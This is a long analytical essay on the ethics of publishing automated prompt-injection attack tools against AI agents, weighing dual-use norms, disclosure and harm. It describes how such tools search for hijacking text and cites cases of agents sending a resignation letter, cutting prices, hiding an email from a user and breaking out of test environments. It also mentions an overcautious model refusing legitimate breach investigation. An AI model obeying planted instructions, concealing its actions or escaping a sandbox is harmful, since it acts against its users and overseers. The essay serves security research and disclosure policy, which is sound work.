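# Publishing Automated Attack Tools Against AI Agents: Dual-Use Norms, Testing on Real Services and Responsible Disclosure

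## What an attack tool for AI agents is, and whom it can harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a user's behalf, for example by reading a mailbox, running code or buying things. Outsiders can hijack an agent using only text, and security researchers now build attack tools that generate such attacks, try them on an agent and improve them with little human work. These tools are dual-use, because a developer (the company or maintainer able to change the agent) can run them to find and repair weak points, and a criminal can run them to exploit those weak points.

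Researchers who build attack tools therefore have to decide whether to publish them, how much to release, where to test them and whom to warn first. Computer security already has customs for most of these decisions. How well those customs fit depends on what the tools do and whom a successful attack harms.

### Agents and prompt injection

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found while probing the agent in its Atlas browser. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The user's inbox also contains a message from a stranger with instructions for the agent. The agent opens the message while doing the task, treats the instructions as if the user had written them, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

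The technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, file or message and an agent that reads the text follows it as instructions. It works because a language model receives all its input as one continuous sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only formatting markers separate the user's request from the contents of an email, and that the model processes both in the same way. Developers can train a model to give the email less authority, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. OpenAI compares the problem to scams aimed at people and considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved.

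Prompt injection differs from a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, in which somebody gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, but in the email case the user is the victim, and the attacker may be anyone able to send them a message. Prompt injections already occur outside research settings. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026.

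### The parts of an attack tool

Guessing at random would almost never produce a working injection. Damianakis and Psounis do the arithmetic: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of fifty tokens. An attack tool is a way of searching that space, and the usual design has four parts:

- a target, meaning the agent or a copy of it, with a task from a user and a slot where an outsider's text would land;
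- a generator, usually another language model, which writes candidate texts for the slot;
- a scorer, which judges how close the agent came to doing what the attacker wanted;
- a loop, which returns the scores to the generator and keeps what works.

The attack tool searches for the planted text *x* that maximises the probability of the attacker's chosen outcome, while keeping the rest of the agent's input fixed (the user's request and the descriptions of the agent's tools).

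In one of the designs that Hofer and colleagues tested, a language model scores each response from 1 to 10, so that the generator can build on attempts that nearly worked. A yes-or-no score would give it nothing to build on until its first success. Ordinary code makes the final verdict by checking whether the email was sent or the money moved. This design needs only the ability to send the agent text and read its responses. It succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on a small open model, against 24.1% for a method that exploits full access to the model's internals. Keeping a model's internals secret is therefore weak protection. Stronger models were harder to attack. On GPT-5, the same design succeeded about 5% of the time, though it broke 30% of the test cases at least once in four attempts.

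*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) presents PIMiner, which adds a memory to this loop. Earlier search tools start from nothing with each new case. PIMiner keeps a library of attack strategies as readable text files, which initially contains only a blank template. For each case, one language model (the router) picks up to three promising files. Another writes an attempt, examines what the agent did, notes why the attempt failed and tries again, up to ten times. It can also use notes from earlier cases in the same batch. At the end of the batch, a "digester" model sorts the successes and failures and revises the library, including the entries on where each strategy does not work. All of these roles run on a commercial model, by default Claude Opus 4.7, so users don't have to train a new one.

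Wang and colleagues built the library on 40 practice cases. Half came from *AgentDojo* (2024), a standard test environment for agents, and half from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, drew from a public attack contest. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic served as practice targets. The researchers then froze the library, which held seven distinct strategies, and attacked nine models on fresh cases. Four of the results, counting a case as broken if any of ten tries succeeded:

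| Model under attack | Also a practice target? | Arena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The samples are small (both figures for Claude Opus 4.5 amount to a single broken case), and most of these models date from 2025. One comparison in the paper also overstates the tool's advantage over humans. PIMiner broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first try in 28.6% of arena cases, compared with 1.0% for human contestants, but the human figure averages every attempt by a crowd of very mixed skill, and PIMiner had already been trained against that model. The top row matters more for publication because it shows that strategies developed on one set of models also worked on a model from a different company, with no further training.

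They were also cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of querying the practice targets at about $20. The attacking side would have cost roughly $127 more at list prices, but a subscription covered it. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training) and keeps in-house. The company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red places directly in a user's message. This rate indicates how much a defender can gain, although it was measured against the same attacker the model trained against.

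### Five things a researcher might release

Arguments about "publishing an attack" often run together things that carry quite different risks on the day they come out.

The narrowest is a flaw, a weakness in a particular product. One such flaw, EchoLeak, allowed an outsider to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. A stranger who reads only a description of a flaw still has to write a working attack, but they know which product to target, and that knowledge stays useful until the developer ships a fix.

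A payload is a specific piece of attacking text. (Damianakis and Psounis reserve the word for the part that states the attacker's request, but many researchers use it for the whole text.) Anyone can reuse a payload without skill, and it may well work if the model, the task and the defences match the original ones. The evidence is mixed on whether payloads work under other conditions. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks built on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, replayed human-written attack emails from a contest on models that had not taken part, and recorded success rates of 58% on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini. A payload's age is therefore a poor guide to its danger, and somebody has to test it on current models to find out. Dziemian and colleagues did this for the 95 payloads they published, which had worked on an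 open Qwen model and failed on every closed model in their contest.

Another kind of tool is a collection of payloads. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct texts from 839 contestants, and Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into one of 444,498. The danger is smaller than these totals suggest, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions from two contests in the merged set achieved their goal. But LLMail-Inject labels each email with the stages it passed, so anyone can pick out the roughly 3,000 that both hijacked the assistant and got past its defences. A collection also provides most of what someone needs to generate new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model distil successful emails into twelve families of technique, then generated 500 new attacks from them. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

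A tool makes new payloads on demand, including for agents that its developers may never have tested. Blocking one payload does little against it, because the next run searches for a way around the block. To start, a stranger needs a capable model to generate attacks, some money, and a target that gives feedback. None of these is guaranteed. Hofer and colleagues found that models with heavy safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks, and PIMiner's success rates depend on the attacker learning after every try whether it worked, which an outsider attacking someone else's mailbox often would not. Wang and colleagues, who built PIMiner, reply reasonably that many agents are open source and an attacker can rehearse on a replica. An attack tool may also have two separable parts, the code and the library it builds. When Wang and colleagues loaded PIMiner's finished library into an older and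 simpler attack program, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as generator, that program's success rate against GPT-4o mini rose from 14% to 52%. A researcher could publish the code and hold back the library, or the reverse, with different consequences.

A benchmark tests agents in simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and code repositories, with realistic tasks, places to insert attack text and automatic scoring. *AgentDojo* has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. A benchmark need not contain strong attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues removed the attack texts from their test kit before releasing it. Someone who downloads such a kit gets no attacks to use on a victim. They do get two of the four parts of an attack tool, the target and the scorer, and PIMiner built its whole library by practising on two such benchmarks.

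### Who is affected

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), the standard ethics framework for computer security research, calls for researchers to systematically list the people and groups their work can affect before they weigh its risks. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides such lists into direct stakeholders, who interact with the research or take part in it, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected only by its consequences.

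The first people an attack tool can harm are an agent's users, because a hijacked agent acts with their accounts and in their name, and they may never notice. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final message showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and gives the user a normal-looking report. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with at least one success against each of the 13 models.

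Developers gain the most from a good attack tool, but they also have to fix the flaws it finds. Operators who deploy agents are in a weaker position because they often build on a model they cannot change. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on a vending machine in its own office, where an agent made by Andon Labs managed stock and prices. The attack got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and to order another item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price. Whoever runs the machine bears such losses. The agent also cancelled the order of another customer, who was a bystander.

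Attacks on agents can also harm bystanders, who are easy to overlook. An agent with access to a mailbox can leak data from anyone who has written to that mailbox, even though the senders never chose to use an agent and may not know that one exists. Researchers cannot realistically ask all of them for permission.

Other researchers need published attacks to check results and test defences, but Davis and colleagues note that these researchers inherit any harm embedded in the material they reuse. The research team itself faces legal and professional risks. *The Menlo Report* also includes "malicious actors" among its stakeholders, to anticipate what they could do with a result. Davis and colleagues list adversaries as indirect stakeholders in their general table. In their worked example of a project that releases a security testing tool (for ordinary network software, not AI agents), adversaries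 are direct stakeholders because they could use the tool to find new flaws in other products.

### Four principles and two ways of judging

*The Menlo Report* takes three of its four principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the American guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research.

Respect for persons means treating people as entitled to decide for themselves, normally by asking for their informed consent. It also covers people who are affected by a study without being its subjects, such as the vending machine's other customer. Beneficence means doing no harm where possible, and otherwise maximising probable benefits and minimising probable harms. It allows some risk, but the benefit weighed against that risk has to be society's, not the researcher's. Justice concerns who carries the burdens and who gets the benefits. Dittrich and Kenneally apply it to the publication of flaws,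 noting that openness may help malicious actors more than developers or users in the short term, since attackers can act on the information faster than defenders can repair the damage. The added principle, respect for law and public interest, calls for legal diligence, transparency about methods and results, and accountability.

The principles can conflict. Transparency about methods favours releasing a tool so that others can check the work, while beneficence may favour withholding it. Many such conflicts reflect an older disagreement in moral philosophy, which *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) explains for security researchers. Consequentialist ethics judges an act by its outcomes and favours the option with the best total of benefits and harms for everyone. Deontological ethics judges by duties and rights, and in its strict form it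 holds that violating someone's rights is wrong even when doing so would produce the best total. USENIX runs one of the main security conferences, and its ethics guidelines for the 2025 meeting link beneficence to consequentialist ethics and respect for persons to deontological ethics.

In one of the cases that Kohno and colleagues constructed, the two views lead to opposite conclusions. Researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and nobody can repair the device. Kohno and colleagues stipulate that no attacker will ever exploit the flaw and that publication would teach the field nothing new. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life. If the researchers disclose the flaw, some frightened patients will refuse the implant or have it removed, and lose those years. The researchers should therefore keep quiet if they are judged by outcomes,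 but disclose if they are judged by rights, because patients are entitled to know what is in their bodies and to make their own choice, even a bad one.

Kohno and colleagues made the case artificially simple so that each view would give a definite answer. With attack tools for AI agents, however, the chance of misuse is above zero but unknown, and publishing a tool may also speed up repairs, so two people who both judge strictly by outcomes can still disagree about whether to publish. Rights-based reasoning is also difficult to apply, because the people with the strongest claim to be asked, such as strangers whose messages are in somebody else's mailbox, are the hardest for a researcher to reach.

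## The case for and against publishing an attack tool

The usual argument for publishing an attack tool concerns consequences, and it needs four premises:

1. Defenders gain from having the tool itself.
2. Attackers gain little, because they already have similar means.
3. A description of the tool, without the code, would not serve defenders as well.
4. Withholding the tool would not stop attackers for long.

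Recent evidence supports the premise about defenders only under certain conditions and considerably weakens the premise about attackers. The premises about descriptions and withholding are also in tension with each other.

### Earlier disputes over tools

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that reported well-known weaknesses in the computers on a network. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins because intruders could run it on other people's networks. Farmer lost a job at Silicon Graphics in the dispute. He and Venema answered that restricting such software had never worked, and that intruders would get hold of it while administrators went without. Break-ins did not rise on the scale critics had predicted.

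SATAN only reported weaknesses, while Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, supplied working exploits, the programs that use a flaw to take control of a machine. Opponents objected that people who could never have written an exploit could now run one. Supporters replied that an administrator needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and that a fix works. Security testers now use Metasploit routinely. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the wider dispute behind such releases, in which many practitioners wanted flaws and tools made public to force defenders to act, while vendors and emergency response teams preferred a private warning and time for a fix.

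The debate extended to language models in July 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published code for bypassing their safeguards. The code automatically searches for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, gets a model to comply. The search needs access to the internals of an open model, but the strings it found also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and defended the release by arguing that the method was simple, similar ones had already appeared, and any determined team would have found it.

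SATAN's good record is weak support for releasing later attack tools. Administrators who ran it could usually fix the weaknesses it found by changing a setting or installing an existing patch. The chatbot companies had no such remedy in 2023, because anyone whose attack string was blocked could run the search again to find another.

### What defenders gain

A developer can use an attack tool to collect injections that work on an agent, then retrain the agent to resist them. If the premise about defenders is right, a tool that finds more attacks should lead to a safer agent.

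*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. The study ran both tools against two small open models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. On one model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The study then retrained each model on each tool's collection in two ways, by imitation of recorded good behaviour and by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Finally, it attacked the retrained agents with three unfamiliar methods, two of which can make about 250 attempts on each task. For each agent, the table shows how many of 40 tasks the most damaging method hijacked.

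| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

Training on the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but only the gap for Qwen3-4B under reinforcement learning is large. The others come to one or two tasks. The test was also harsh. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the team picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The results show that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much a tool helps a defender. They do not show that retraining left an agent easier to hijack than no retraining would have, because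 the comparison is between two training sets.

He and colleagues suspect repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that works, it can collect rewards by reusing the technique on task after task in new words. To measure this, they had a language model extract the technique behind each attack and built a dictionary of techniques from the results. A second model then graded how fully the dictionary explained attacks from an unfamiliar source, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted downwards early in the run. PIPETTE, their own system, pays the attacking model a bonus for novelty:

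bonus = *s* × (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and *E* is the share of the attack that known techniques already explain. A reworded copy of an old attack therefore gets almost no bonus. With this bonus, the score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60, and attackers who kept rewriting their attacks succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks against agents hardened with the full system. PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, so these results cannot be attributed to the extra variety alone.

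An attack tool that keeps rediscovering the same technique may be nearly as useful to a criminal as a varied one, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. It may be much less useful to a developer, who has to defend against many. A high success rate reported in a paper is therefore better evidence of a tool's value to attackers than of its value to defenders.

Retraining can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of them before training, 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning and 15% to 16% after imitation learning. One likely reason is that a model retrained this way abandons tasks whenever the material it reads contains anything phrased as a command. A developer who downloads an attack tool therefore needs access to the model's weights and a training method that keeps the agent useful.

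The companies with the most users already have all of this. OpenAI, for example, has its Atlas attacker and GPT-Red. An outside tool gives such a developer only the techniques that its own tool missed. Those may be worth having, since a single tool easily repeats itself, but the developer would get them just as well if the tool were handed over privately instead of published. Happe and colleagues describe a parallel with an AI model that finds flaws in ordinary software. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had limited public access, and identified 423 security fixes for the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

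The argument that publication helps defenders is stronger for small companies. A small company that deploys an agent on someone else's model cannot retrain the model, but it can test the agent, restrict what the agent may do and filter what it reads. Such a company is unlikely to have a private attack tool or to be on anyone's list of trusted partners. Publication also helps other researchers. Because PISmith and RL-Hammer were public, He and colleagues could expose the blind spot in both tools, whereas outsiders may not notice a blind spot in a company's private attack tool.

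### What attackers gain from a tool aimed at agents

If attackers already had equivalent means, their attacks on real agents should be about as good as those in research papers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) is the best test of this so far. It studies GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there now run agents that sort bug reports and review proposed code, and anyone with an account can write text that these agents will read.

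Nakibly and Babo scanned 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, most of them from between August 2025 and September 2026, for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives in full. They sorted the results twice with language models, checked them against the projects' own templates and manually reviewed the remaining 5,251 items. This left 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI agents, two thirds of which came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items scanned. Of these, 19 tried to steal passwords or other secrets, 16 tried to get the agent to do the attacker a favour, and 8 tried to make it give a false verdict, such as approving a report it should have stopped. Four more attacks turned up in the introductory files of two million popular projects.

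The attackers chose their targets carefully. Nineteen of the attacks targeted projects run by six prominent technology companies, and nine named the victim agent's own tools or output fields, which someone would learn only by reading the project's configuration. But few worked when Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models acting as the targeted agents, using simulated tools to prevent harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, carried out eight in whole or in part, and the other four models carried out none. Removing the hidden comments before the model read the text stopped every attack, though it would also disable the hidden notes that many projects rely on.

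The low number of attacks gives some support to the case for publication. Researchers had already released several attack tools, but there was no visible surge in attacks among new bug reports and proposed changes. The monthly count was 15 in June 2026, including eleven near-identical items from one account, then 5, 8 and 4 in the next three months. All the figures are lower bounds because the scan did not count attacks written in visible text.

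The poor quality of the GitHub attacks is a reason not to publish. PIMiner broke more than half of its test cases on GPT-5.1. The comparison is rough, because PIMiner had ten tries per case and faced older models, while each GitHub attack had one try. But if even part of the gap is real, better methods exist that these attackers are not using. Similar methods can exist in the research literature without most attackers being able to use them, and a free, packaged tool would make them usable. Metasploit's opponents similarly worried that it would help people who could run an exploit but not write one.

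It is unclear how many of these attackers are criminals. Some may be researchers, since six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove an attack worked, and several of the target projects pay rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count such probes as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. They also cite a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of real résumés, presumably put there by job applicants. Google has measured an increase in malicious injections on the web, but none of these figures is evidence that organised criminals are running automated attack tools against agents.

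### ARTEX and the limits of withdrawal

ARTEX shows how fast criminals can adopt a packaged tool. Unlike PIMiner, it uses AI agents to break into ordinary computer networks. A user connects a language model of their choice, and ARTEX sets up a group of agents that divide the stages of a break-in. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARTEX was released for free in July 2026 and that criminal and espionage groups were using it by late August. The FBI later warned of ARTEX campaigns against targets worldwide, including hospitals, banks, governments and chip makers.

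According to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), six known groups used the tool to speed up their existing work, such as scouting networks and attacking passwords. This partly supports the premise that attackers have similar means, since these groups could break into networks before ARTEX existed. Their decision to adopt it suggests that even capable attackers save time by using free tools. ARTEX also made hacking accessible to less skilled people. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes it as a tool that automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills.

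ARTEX's author, who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27, removed the code from GitHub in October and left a statement in its place. Cox (2026) quotes it in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*. Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent", and announced that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no further updates. But Cox spoke to several people who were still giving the code to anyone who wanted it. On 9 November TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that researchers had found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet. The company ThreatBook also discontinued the open version of a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that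 independent copies remain available.

Publication is therefore hard to reverse, while a researcher who holds a tool back can still release it later. When the evidence about misuse is thin, this is a reason to wait, although waiting also does harm if defenders would have used the tool in the meantime. Some defenders did use ARTEX. Roh and colleagues ran it unmodified on closed networks to test a defence that plants decoys in a web application and diverts a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy. ARTEX broke into 15 of 20 undefended applications and none of the 20 defended ones. The experiment helped to show that the defence works against a tool real attackers use, but there would have been little need to show this if ARTEX had not been released.

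### Whether a description would do, and how long withholding works

Researchers who publish code often point out that readers cannot check a result from a description alone. In the GitHub study, for example, an automatic classifier labelled 1,019 hidden passages as attacks, but manual review upheld only 32 of them. Another 11 attacks were among passages the classifier had labelled differently, which brought the total to 43. A paper that reported only the classifier's count would have exaggerated the problem more than twentyfold, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing. Nakibly and Babo released their detection program and every finding with a note on the reasoning. Their release gave attackers little, because the program detects attacks rather than writing them, and 34 of the 43 attack texts were still online on GitHub.

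Publishing an attack tool's code allows the same sort of checking but carries more risk. A detailed account of the method and results on a shared benchmark support part of that checking, but they don't let another team run the tool on next year's models to see whether the old results still hold.

Some evidence also supports the claim that withholding a tool delays attackers only briefly. The parts of an attack tool are simple, PIMiner's library was cheap to build, and language models can write much of the code. Happe and colleagues observe that people with no training in the field can now get a model to write attack software for them. Cox reports that, besides ARTEX, attackers have several independent frameworks with the same purpose, including CAIRN and PentAGI. If one author had kept such a tool private, attackers could have used a different one.

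However, it is hard to fully accept both premises. If a competent attacker can read a paper and rebuild the tool in a week, so can a competent developer, which means the description is enough for developers. If rebuilding takes months of expert work, developers do need the code, but withholding it also delays attackers by months.

A supporter of release can reply that one attacker who rebuilds the tool can pass it to all the others, while thousands of small operators would each have to rebuild it for themselves. This is plausible for small operators but much less so for large developers, who have the staff to rebuild almost anything they read about. The argument also suggests a narrower remedy than publication, which is to give the tool to selected defenders. But someone has to choose those defenders in advance, and one who was left out may not get access in time during an emergency. Happe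 and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an OpenAI agent, the commercial model it preferred refused to help because the model's safeguards treated the work as hacking. The company switched to an open model that it could run without anyone's permission.

### A small model of the harm

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Harm here is the total number of successful attacks, which is the number per week multiplied by the number of weeks users are exposed.

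| What happens to the flaw | Attacks per week | Weeks exposed | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Published and fixed | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Published and never fixed | 10 | 50 | 500 |

In a hypothetical case, a few attackers find an unpublished flaw on their own and exploit it quietly for a year. Publication would bring in many more attackers, but it would also alert the developer. Users would be better off if a fix followed within six weeks, but without a fix, publication would make the harm five times worse.

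In general, publication reduces harm when it shortens the exposure by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate. In the fixed case, exposure falls by a factor of more than eight (from 50 weeks to 6) while attacks rise by a factor of five. At these rates, the developer has ten weeks to finish the repair before publication does more harm than silence. The first two premises concern these two factors, with the shorter exposure as the gain to defenders and the higher attack rate as the gain to attackers. If attackers gained little, so that publication raised the rate only from 2 to 3 a week, an unfixed flaw would lead to 150 attacks, and the mistake of publishing would be much less harmful.

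Often nobody knows in advance whether a flaw will be fixed. If the probability of a fix is *p*, the expected number of attacks after publication is 60*p* + 500(1 − *p*), which is below 100 only if *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. When a flaw affects many products, the same threshold applies to the share that get fixed. If eleven products have the flaw and developers repair ten, publication leads to 10 × 60 + 500 = 1,100 attacks, the same number as not publishing. If two of the eleven go unrepaired because they have no active maintainer, the total rises to 1,540. A researcher with excellent contacts at the large companies can therefore still do net harm by publishing if a few products are unmaintained.

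Repairs to AI agents are also likely to be partial, given OpenAI's doubts about a full solution, and small differences in their quality can determine whether publication leads to fewer attacks than silence. Suppose that retraining after six weeks blocks nine attacks in ten. There are then 60 attacks before the repair and 44 after it (one a week for 44 weeks), for a total of 104, slightly more than with silence. If the repair blocks nineteen in twenty, the total is 82, and publication again leads to fewer attacks.

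An attack tool complicates the calculation because it keeps finding new flaws. Users are exposed in any week when at least one flaw the tool can find is unrepaired. If attackers find a new flaw as soon as the developer repairs the old one, users are exposed for all 50 weeks and suffer 500 attacks, even if each repair takes no more than six weeks. Publishing the tool is better than silence only if users are exposed for fewer than ten weeks in total. The first repair takes six, so users can be exposed for fewer than four of the remaining 44. To stay within that limit, the developer has to run the tool on every new version before release and repair the flaws it finds. A large developer might manage this, but nobody will do it for an abandoned product.

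Another assumption in the model is that the developer learns nothing without publication. If the researchers warn the developer privately and a fix still takes six weeks, there are only 12 attacks in total, at the low rate of 2 a week. The case for publishing therefore depends on what publication adds to a private warning, such as pressure on a developer who ignores warnings or help for operators the researchers could not have reached individually.

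Real events provide estimates for some of these quantities. The GitHub scan of new bug reports and proposed changes found 32 attempted attacks across the whole site in about seventeen weeks, or roughly two a week, and most would probably have failed. Criminals were using ARTEX within two months of its release, so a researcher who hopes developers will finish their repairs before attackers notice should assume they have weeks rather than years.

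### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents that carry out attacks differ from older security tools in three ways at once. They are writing about tools like ARTEX, so some of these differences may not apply to a tool that writes prompt injections.

A traditional program gives mostly the same output when it repeats a scan. An attack agent may take a different route each time because a language model makes its decisions, and its explanation for the route may be invented. Users can also make the tool stronger after its release by replacing the model, without any work from the tool's author. Happe and Cito reported that their attack agent, Cochise, had success rates 16 to 25 times higher with a newer generation of models. Researchers in this field have often defended publication by saying that their prototypes were too weak for real misuse, but that can stop being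 true when a new model is released.

Much the same applies to PIMiner, because its user can replace the commercial model it runs on with a better one. But the models under attack also improve, so a published tool could become more or less dangerous over time. Its success rate at publication is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it will be later.

The impact of a general attack agent is indeterminate because its author cannot list what it will affect. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the vendor and wait for a fix, but the author of a general attack agent has nobody in particular to warn. Happe and colleagues conclude that disclosure in the usual form is practically infeasible for such a tool, though its users can and should still report the flaws it finds. Attack agents can also go beyond their intended targets. During security evaluations in 2026, agents from OpenAI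 and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and compromised outside services.

Only part of this applies to tools aimed at agents. PIMiner's strategies worked on models from developers whose models it had never practised on, so its creators could not have listed every affected product. But most agents run on models from a handful of companies, and a researcher can warn those companies without knowing which products use their models. The danger of a tool straying beyond its target is also smaller. An injection is text that does nothing until an agent reads it, and in a simulated mailbox the damage stays inside the simulation. But if someone plants the text in a real mailbox, the hijacked agent's actions are as hard to predict as anything ARTEX does, because they depend on the permissions the victim has given the agent.

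The third kind concerns the tool's users. Breaking into networks used to take years of training, and Happe and colleagues point out that this training taught professional ethics as well as skill. A tool that anyone can run for the price of a model subscription lets people attack without the skill or the ethics. This is also true of tools aimed at agents, unless the attacker lacks the feedback the tool needs.

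According to Happe and colleagues, the combination of properties is new. Metasploit made attacks available to more people, but it contained a curated set of exploits and its operator chose the target. When only one property changes, controls on the others can compensate. A tool that writes prompt injections seems to fall between Metasploit and ARTEX. Its behaviour and range of users are as open-ended as ARTEX's, but its operator still chooses the target and has to deliver the text.

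### Who is responsible for misuse

Because so much is unsettled when a tool is released, the parties involved can blame one another when something goes wrong. Happe and colleagues assign the main responsibility to the person who runs the tool, much as an employer answers for the foreseeable actions of an agent acting on its behalf. The makers of the tool and of the underlying model may still share the blame. Such tools commonly require a person to approve each step as a safeguard, but this only prevents accidents, because a criminal will approve everything.

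In discussing the tool-maker's responsibility, Happe and colleagues consider a strict theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. When many people's harmless actions combine to cause harm, the theory by default holds everyone whose contribution mattered fully responsible, whatever they intended. Happe and colleagues object that people are normally blamed only for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. They imagine a tool-maker who builds in the best available safeguards to keep an attack agent on its authorised target. A user later swaps in a more capable model, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The tool-maker helped cause the harm, but blaming them would mean judging their decision by knowledge that did not exist when they made it.

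The objection is sound, but it protects tool-makers only when a safeguard fails in a way they did not foresee. It does not cover ordinary misuse of a tool that has no safeguards, and since ARTEX nobody who publishes a capable attack tool can call such misuse unforeseeable. Autumn-27's statement appeals to intention, which matters on some moral views. Under the test that Happe and colleagues propose, however, blame depends on what an author could have expected in July 2026 from a free program that breaks into networks with little human help. The failed withdrawals also show that an author can prevent the harm mainly before publication, so most of what a tool-maker can be blamed for is the single decision to release the tool.

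Happe and colleagues argue that a model-maker bears part of the responsibility if it took too little care or deliberately trained the model for harm. When a tool targets AI agents, the same company can be the maker of both the attacking model and the models under attack. PIMiner, for example, used one Claude model to attack others. Such a company can make its models refuse to write injections, which hinders both criminals and honest testers, and it can also train the targeted models to resist them.

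Attacks on agents also involve the attacked agent's operator, whom Happe and colleagues discuss only briefly. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to give an agent that sorts bug reports no secrets and only the write access its job requires, since a hijacked agent can misuse only what it has. They also found that only one of the attacked projects had deleted the attack text from its pages. A published tool does more harm when operators are careless, but this does not excuse the tool's author, who can foresee that carelessness as easily as criminals' interest in the tool.

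Happe and colleagues make two recommendations to toolmakers that apply directly to tools for attacking agents. Toolmakers should publish a safety review that explains what the tool will refuse to do, what it cannot reliably refuse because a model makes the decisions, and how someone might modify it. They should also name the exact models used and test the tool with at least two, to separate the tool's contribution from the model's. If most of the success comes from the model, withholding the code offers little protection, and the danger will grow with each new model that a user can plug in.

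## Testing on local copies and simulated services

An attack tool can do harm before anyone publishes it. Researchers have to run an attack on an agent to learn whether it works, and a hijacked agent may leak real data, send real messages or install a stranger's software. Researchers can prevent most of this harm by testing in an environment they control, but the agent may behave differently there than it does in real use.

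### Five test environments

A successful attack in a benchmark such as *AgentDojo* changes only a few invented records, so the test harms no user, bystander or operator. The attack texts can still do harm if they become public.

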